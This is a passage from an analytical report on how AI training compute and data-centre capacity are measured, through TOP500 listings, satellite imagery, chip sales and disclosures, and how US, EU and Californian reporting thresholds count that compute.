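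LineShine's appearance in June 2026 complicates the sanctions explanation, because US restrictions were still in force. Experts told Reuters that Beijing might have wanted to show self-sufficiency. This is plausible, but the unlisted machines of 2021 also used Chinese designs, so domestic chips alone don't explain why China submitted this machine and not those. Perhaps the government had changed its mind about what it gains from publicity.

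The return has been selective so far. TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system in November. A smaller new entry, a China Telecom cloud platform, uses processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies, so its listing, too, publicizes Chinese hardware.

### Absence without secrecy

Some operators stay off the list because they think HPL is a bad test. NCSA, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, announced that it would not submit its Blue Waters machine "this fall or any other time". The National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds NCSA, approved the decision. NCSA's *Blue Waters history* explains that HPL tests a single characteristic of a computer and doesn't represent the needs of scientists. NCSA was open about the machine. It held a public dedication in 2013 and published the speeds that real scientific programs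 reached on it.

The Next Platform reported in 2025 that NCSA was still boycotting the list, along with China's national laboratories. A count of entries leaves out the unsubmitted machines of both, although NCSA publicised its machine and the Chinese laboratories mostly kept quiet about theirs.

Commercial AI companies may not care about the TOP500, since a place on a scientific ranking would do little for their business. ServeTheHome found that only four of the new systems on the June 2023 list had H100s, although a few dozen of the chips were enough to qualify. Nvidia was selling every H100 it could make, so many customers must have owned that many.

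### What if a listing triggered legal duties?

Prestige has rewarded operators for appearing to have large systems or many of them, while a legal duty or the risk of sanctions gives them a reason to appear to have less computing power. The TOP500 cannot counter either incentive, because a machine's owner decides whether to submit it and what counts as part of it.

If a law required the operator of every machine on the TOP500 to report its AI work, the duty would fall mainly on universities, weather services and companies with no large AI models. In November 2026 the minimum score for the list was 2.857 petaflop/s, which about 73 H100s could reach at Eagle's rate per chip. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips would need about 11 years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of one exaflop/s would exclude such small machines, but only five machines exceed it, and public research centres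 run all five.

A company could avoid a reporting duty tied to the TOP500 by not submitting its machines, and most AI companies already don't submit theirs. Public laboratories might keep submitting, since their governments already know about the machines and a high rank helps to justify the budget. The law would therefore cover few of its intended targets, and the TOP500 could lose some of its remaining commercial entries, including Eagle.

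Under a reporting rule that applied above a certain speed, owners would still split systems, but to avoid reporting them. The software company's 19 entries raised the count of systems in 2023, and the same division could leave every part below the rule's threshold. Bank customers do much the same when they break up a cash deposit to avoid a report. The law itself would therefore have to define what counts as a single machine, for instance by common ownership and fast connections between the chips, and apply its threshold to the whole machine.

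A law requiring submission would put the missing machines on the list, at least those in the country that passed it, but it would not make the scores reliable. An operator needs the hardware to get a high HPL score, but can get a low one by tuning the run poorly or using only part of the machine. This hardly matters while operators compete for rank. If a high score brought obligations, regulators could no longer assume that operators were trying their best. They would have to inspect the chips and connections directly, and the speed test would then add little.

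Audits would work better against inflation. ServeTheHome found the 19 entries from the published site identifiers, and the organisers could do the same before each edition. They could also ask why one site needs so many entries, and publish counts by site beside the counts by system. The audits would still cover only submitted machines.

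## What do satellite images, chip sales and outside estimates reveal?

A company can keep a machine off the TOP500 by not submitting it, but it still has to house, cool and power the machine, and somebody has to buy the chips. Researchers use the traces this leaves in satellite images, permits and company accounts to estimate how much AI computing capacity exists. Their estimates cover far more of that capacity than the TOP500 does. They work best for the capacity of a large site, less well for who uses it, and worst for how much compute went into a particular model.

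### Databases of clusters and data centres

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors, describes a dataset of about 500 AI machines that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. The team searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and, as Epoch AI explains, used the language model GPT-4o to extract machine names from the results. They added TOP500 entries with many GPUs, then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and start date by hand. A machine qualified if it had chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine at the time.

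The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth. Hardware costs and power needs roughly doubled each year. Companies' share of total capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities, which supply most of the fastest machines on the TOP500, fell below 20%.

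Growth since then has been faster than that trend. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, a machine in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX), with a peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Growth of 2.5 times a year would have taken the record to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by June 2026, but Epoch AI estimates about 11 × 10²⁰ for that month at Colossus 2, a newer site in the same city. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

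Pilz and co-authors compared the dataset's total with estimates of chip production and concluded that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Coverage is better for the machines that matter most to regulators, as the dataset includes about half of those used in the 25 largest known training runs. Google's machines are a particular gap because the company uses its own chips, called TPUs, and rarely publicises where it installs them.

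Estimates of national shares depend heavily on what the data leave out. In the dataset, the United States hosts about 75% of capacity and China 15%. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first measures hosting and the second ownership, and their dates are months apart. But a "Chinese share" quoted without saying which is meant is ambiguous.

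Outsiders cannot check the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's dataset because Epoch AI removes their names and links and keeps the full records private to protect its data sources. It also rounds the machines' values to one significant figure, so a published value of 20,000 chips could mean anything from 15,000 to 25,000. Pilz and co-authors think Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but judge that this has not reduced their coverage.

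Epoch AI aimed to add major clusters to this dataset within a month of their announcement, but it has since replaced the dataset with one that starts from buildings. The newer database has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

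Researchers find the sites through news reports, company statements and other databases, or by searching satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, a large AI data centre has rows of cooling units and backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

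The cooling equipment matters because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI compiled the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on visible features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, from which the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

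The specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

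Permits help catch such mistakes. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often states the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Many other countries publish less, so the method works best where governments already have the most information.

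It also works badly for some designs. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but not how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies and doesn't publish it. Other researchers would therefore struggle to reproduce either group's estimates in full.

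Database entries can lag behind construction. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the estimate for mid-June. The database now lists 1,246 MW. Some of the increase may have happened shortly before the update, but a reader in October had no way to tell whether capacity had already grown.

### From chillers to training compute

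Colossus 2 is a good test of the method because researchers counted its cooling units before the owner published the number of chips. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records 121 chillers on 8 September, which could support about 200 MW.

The next step is to divide the power by the needs of one chip. A GB200, the version of Nvidia's B200 that is most common in large clusters, needs about 1,833 watts including its share of the server. Network and other equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 2,090 watts:

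200,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W per chip ≈ 96,000 chips.

SpaceX later stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". The estimate from the chillers is 13% too low, which is a good result for a calculation based on photographs of fans. SemiAnalysis had separately counted roughly 110,000 GB200s.

The calculation requires knowing the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts on the same basis, so 200 MW would support about 138,000 of them. But a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 96,000 GB200s amount to about 243,000 H100-equivalents. Someone who assumed the chips were H100s would have overestimated their number and underestimated the computing capacity by more than 40%. When no document names the chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

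A GB200's peak speed at 16 bits is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With 40% utilisation, a run of 90 days would reach

96,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ s ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table varies these assumptions within ordinary limits. The range for the number of chips applies Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 in each direction.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 69,000 | 96,000 | 134,000 |
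| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The highest result is 23 times the lowest, mostly because of assumptions unrelated to the satellite images. Those assumptions would still leave a 12-fold range if every chip were known exactly. Every column is still above 10²⁶ FLOP. The result would fall just below that threshold only if utilisation were as low as the 11% reported for xAI's fleet and the other assumptions were at their low values. The chillers were therefore good evidence in September 2025 that xAI would soon have a cluster capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, whatever xAI said about its plans.

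Images can also reveal when an owner exaggerates a site's capacity, because they can show how much cooling equipment is installed. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 had only 350 MW of cooling when it was supposed to have reached a gigawatt. AI companies have reasons to look large to investors and customers, as supercomputer manufacturers do on the TOP500.

Satellite images are not good at tracking a site while its equipment is changing. For September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the original Colossus, now called Colossus 1, from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents because some chillers had gone and the site's substation appeared unconnected. It restored the higher figure for November because the substation was due to start operating in the autumn, but images confirmed the connection only in February 2026. The chips may have been in the building throughout. Epoch AI's *Colossus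 1* (2026) gives the full timeline.

### Chip sales, company accounts and electricity

A count of sites will always miss the smaller ones. Researchers can estimate total compute from chip sales, because a few companies design nearly all the world's AI chips and most of them publish accounts.

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts from the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split this revenue by chip type, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. The prices are uncertain, partly because some customers buy chips alone and others buy complete servers.

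In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. Because the errors are in opposite directions, the model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

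The other estimates are weaker. Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which helps produce them, and from an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, but some aren't installed until months later.

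Sales figures are most useful for showing who owns chips. They say much less about who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
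| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed that its total power was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also divides OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the power-based estimate. The two methods differ more for 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

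The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI may have had reasons to skew the comparison. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference. Epoch AI keeps the estimate but gives it a wider margin of error.

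Outsiders can only guess how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity goes to their AI laboratories. This is why the interval for Google DeepMind is so wide, even though Google publishes audited accounts.

Electricity records are often incomplete. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre projects, Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025 and had requested another 150 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment could already draw 278 MW by then. xAI was also using gas turbines on the site, so an estimate based only on the grid connection would have missed about half of the power the equipment could draw.

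Epoch AI says average consumption at large AI data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Unlike a photograph, a meter reading would show how busy a site was, but it wouldn't show what kind of work the site was doing.

### Why training looks like everything else

The chips that train a model can also run it for users or test research ideas. All three activities use the same buildings and cooling, and a large site may do all of them at once for several customers. Some clusters lack the fast network connections that a very large training run needs, but those connections are inside the building, so satellite images don't show them. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from other uses, because most of its chips are generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as answering users.

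Satellite images did not show that a different developer had taken over the computing capacity at Colossus 1. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of it, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June, but an image from 15 June showed no major change since February apart from some solar panels. Outsiders knew that a different company was now responsible for any training there only because the companies had announced the agreement.

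Financial documents give some idea of how developers divide their computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of the final runs that produced released models with total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. They accounted for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had published their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. At all three companies, the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

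Inference takes a further share. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that, or roughly 7%, went to final training runs. An outsider who assumed the whole fleet was training one model would have overestimated the run by more than a factor of ten. But Denain and Wu point out that final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably higher than their share of the cost.

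Three companies are a small sample, and the Chinese figures also depend on guesses. The estimated cost of the final run for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, has a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Even with errors that large, final runs would probably still be a minority of the spending, but the exact percentages might change.

### Estimates for single models

Most reporting rules concern models, whose training compute can't be estimated from photographs of cooling equipment as a data center's capacity can. Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute with whichever of the two formulas given earlier the developer's disclosures allow. If a developer publishes too little for either, the estimate may have to be based on the model's test scores.

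The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to calculate its training compute in two ways. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would have supplied 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two disclosures imply a utilisation of 35%. That is plausible, so neither figure is likely to be badly wrong. Meta was similarly open about Llama 3.1 405B, and different methods all put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

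When developers disclose less, outside estimates depend more on assumptions. OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. It didn't give the precision or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit precision, because a large company would probably have been using it by then, and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

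For recent closed models, outsiders have to guess even the number of chips. Relying partly on satellite images, Epoch AI assumed that one OpenAI run, apparently the one for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, those ranges give between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the lower figure falls to 0.9 × 10²⁶. The run probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but this evidence alone would not prove it.

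The estimate for GPT-5 is mainly a comparison with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute because OpenAI had found more to gain from post-training and, under pressure from competitors, didn't take the time to scale that up further. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments, since its projected spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rule would therefore treat GPT-5 differently depending on whether it counted the experiments.

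Test scores are the weakest basis for estimating training compute. Researchers plot scores against compute for models whose training compute they know, then find the amount at which a typical model would match the score of the model in question. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It labelled the figure "low-precision" and described the model as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4 that could confirm this.

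This method assumes that the developer was no more efficient than its competitors. A company with better data or algorithms gets a higher score from the same compute, so the estimate comes out too high. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high, so the error may be common. The method also can't test whether compute still predicts ability, because it assumes that it does.

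Epoch AI rates the training compute estimates in its *Data on AI Models* as "confident" (accurate to within a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 30). If a speculative estimate is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, a range that includes both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ threshold used elsewhere. Even a confident estimate must exceed 3 × 10²⁶ to rule out a true figure below 10²⁶. By comparison, the European Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

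The leading American developers now disclose less than they used to. OpenAI published the parameters, training tokens and total compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, data and compute. Developers who release a model's files don't always disclose how they trained it, either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of the top models whose files anyone can download. It also notes that Epoch AI lists the hardware for only 38% of closed models, including cases where the developer didn't report it directly.

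Information about companies' computing fleets has improved in the meantime. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and the stock-market filings of SpaceX, MiniMax and Z.ai contain previously unpublished figures on chips or computing costs. Investors want to know how much computing a company has and what it costs, but they have less reason to ask how many operations went into training one model. More listings may therefore not bring back the figures that technical reports used to contain.

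### How large a run could outsiders miss?

Epoch AI's database generally includes American data centres only if they will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days described earlier would need about 32,500 H100s drawing 47 MW, or about 13,000 GB200s drawing 27 MW. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period would need less than 3 MW with GB200s. Someone could therefore exceed the thresholds in current rules at a site too small for the database, or by renting part of a well-known site.

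Site surveys are better at showing which developers could exceed a threshold. Even at the low end of the estimated interval, SpaceXAI used 551,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of them would have been enough for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The other four developers in the table would have needed even smaller shares of their chips. A regulator that received no report from one of these developers would have good reason to ask why, although the developer might truthfully answer that it had spread its chips across smaller runs.

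Chip sales could rule out a large run only in a country or company with very few chips. Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's total, they had at least 650,000, enough for 20 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the operators' records or inspections of the machines could show how those companies divided their chips, and therefore whether any of them carried out such a run.

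## Which rules require reporting, and what exactly do they count?

Of the rules below, only the EU's AI Act currently requires developers to notify an authority when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. A US executive order required similar reports from 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. California and New York use a compute threshold to decide which developers must publish safety information and report incidents.

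### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them, had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's parameters and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

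A dual-use foundation model was a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. That is hard to judge before the model exists, so the order also set numbers, which applied until Commerce chose others:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations
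- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and network connections of over 100 gigabits per second.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. About 33 H100s could reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so it could have covered a well-equipped university laboratory.

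The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Commerce used this power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

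### The 2024 proposed rule

A survey reaches only the companies the government already knows about. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent system that would have required companies to report without being asked. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches (Federal Register, 2024).

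Anyone planning in the next six months to carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or to acquire a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, would have had to email BIS every quarter. For example, a notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing further to declare would have had to confirm that each quarter.

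The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention behind the formula 6 × N × D. Otherwise, a developer could have counted the pair as one and reported a run of 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.95 × 10²⁶. For clusters, BIS excluded the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise for "sparse" calculations. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. But it didn't specify a numerical precision, and a cluster that needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits needs only half as many at 8 bits.

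The proposal also applied the threshold to a "training run", whereas the executive order had applied it to a model. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but didn't explain whether a developer had to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model.

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours of work a year in total. In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as unfinished. Two months later, the executive order was revoked, and with it the instruction that BIS had been carrying out. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could demand the same information again.

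### A reportable run on an unreportable cluster

The order's thresholds for models and clusters did not match. The 32,500 H100s in the earlier example can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but their combined peak speed at 16 bits is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a third of the cluster threshold. Even their 8-bit peak, 6.4 × 10¹⁹, is below it. The developer would therefore have had to report the model, but the owner of the chips would not have had to report the cluster.

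A cluster exactly at the threshold, with 40% utilisation, would finish the same run in

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10⁶ s ≈ 29 days.

A slightly smaller cluster could therefore have trained three such models in 90 days without its owner having to report the cluster. The threshold would have had to be about 3 × 10¹⁹ to cover every cluster capable of a 10²⁶ run in 90 days.

The order was also vague about which peak speed to use. With 8-bit numbers and sparsity, the same 32,500 chips have an advertised peak of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, above the threshold. An owner could have put the cluster above or below the threshold by choosing which line of Nvidia's datasheet to use. Under the 2024 proposal, which excluded sparsity, the cluster would have been below the threshold at both 16 and 8 bits.

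For American developers, the mismatch did limited harm, because they had to report the model regardless of the cluster's size. The government mainly lost a way to cross-check those reports against a list of machines.

The gap was more serious for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order told Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign company that rented the 32,500 H100s could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations without triggering a report, because its cluster was below the speed threshold.

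### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. In the example, 3,250 H100s would reach it in 90 days, at a chip cost of about $13 million. The law applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider, usually the developer, must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

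The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because providers allocate chips well in advance, in its guidelines the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks begin then, possibly months before the model is finished. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout development. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

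The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and comply with its duties while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards have made the model safe is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, so staying under the threshold gives a provider less assurance in the EU than it did under the American order.

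The guidelines also set a second threshold, 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to notify anyone that they have passed 10²³ FLOP. Models that perform only a narrow task are exempt, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

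### What the EU counts

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the law uses the "cumulative" amount of computation. The Commission interprets this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model, including safety tests |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including examples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
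| Earlier training of models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Training a parent model used for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Under the EU's rules, a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Research that only teaches staff how to train better doesn't count, so the total for GPT-5 would include the final run but leave out most of the experiments.

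Whether Reflection AI's Beam exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may depend on whether reinforcement learning counts as training compute. Its pretraining used 3.3 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. Its four-week reinforcement-learning campaign used 10,500 chips. If these had the same peak speed as the pretraining chips, they could have performed at most 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an average utilisation of 9–12% would have been enough to take Beam's total past the threshold.

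Most of those chips were generating attempts at tasks, probably at low utilisation, so Beam may well have stayed below the threshold. The guidelines don't mention these attempts by name, but their treatment of synthetic data suggests that a developer should count the compute used to generate them. A developer who counted only pretraining could be wrong about which duties apply.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

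### Models that someone else has modified

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new model is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it would take about 4,100 H100s running for 90 days. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

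If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This fallback makes the rule workable without disclosure, but a developer's secrecy lowers the threshold for companies that modify its model. For example, a company modifying Llama could use almost four times as much compute before becoming a provider as one modifying an equally large model whose developer had disclosed nothing.

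When the original developer continues training its own model, the one-third rule doesn't apply. The Commission treats everything after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model, so the developer keeps adding compute to the same total.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI, partly because technical standards were late, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the two-week deadline. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows both provisions unchanged.

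Enforcement changed much more. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can now also demand information, evaluate models and have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

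The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be best placed to know that a company has understated the size of a training run. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

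The office has limited capacity for technical checks. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but recalculating every developer's training compute from raw logs would be a large task for a team that size.

The law also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Outsiders could learn from a complete list which models have crossed a compute threshold and which the Commission has designated for other reasons, information that neither the TOP500 nor satellite images can provide. The list need not include compute figures, because the law protects trade secrets.

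### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 2024 federal proposal had left open whether to count these later stages.

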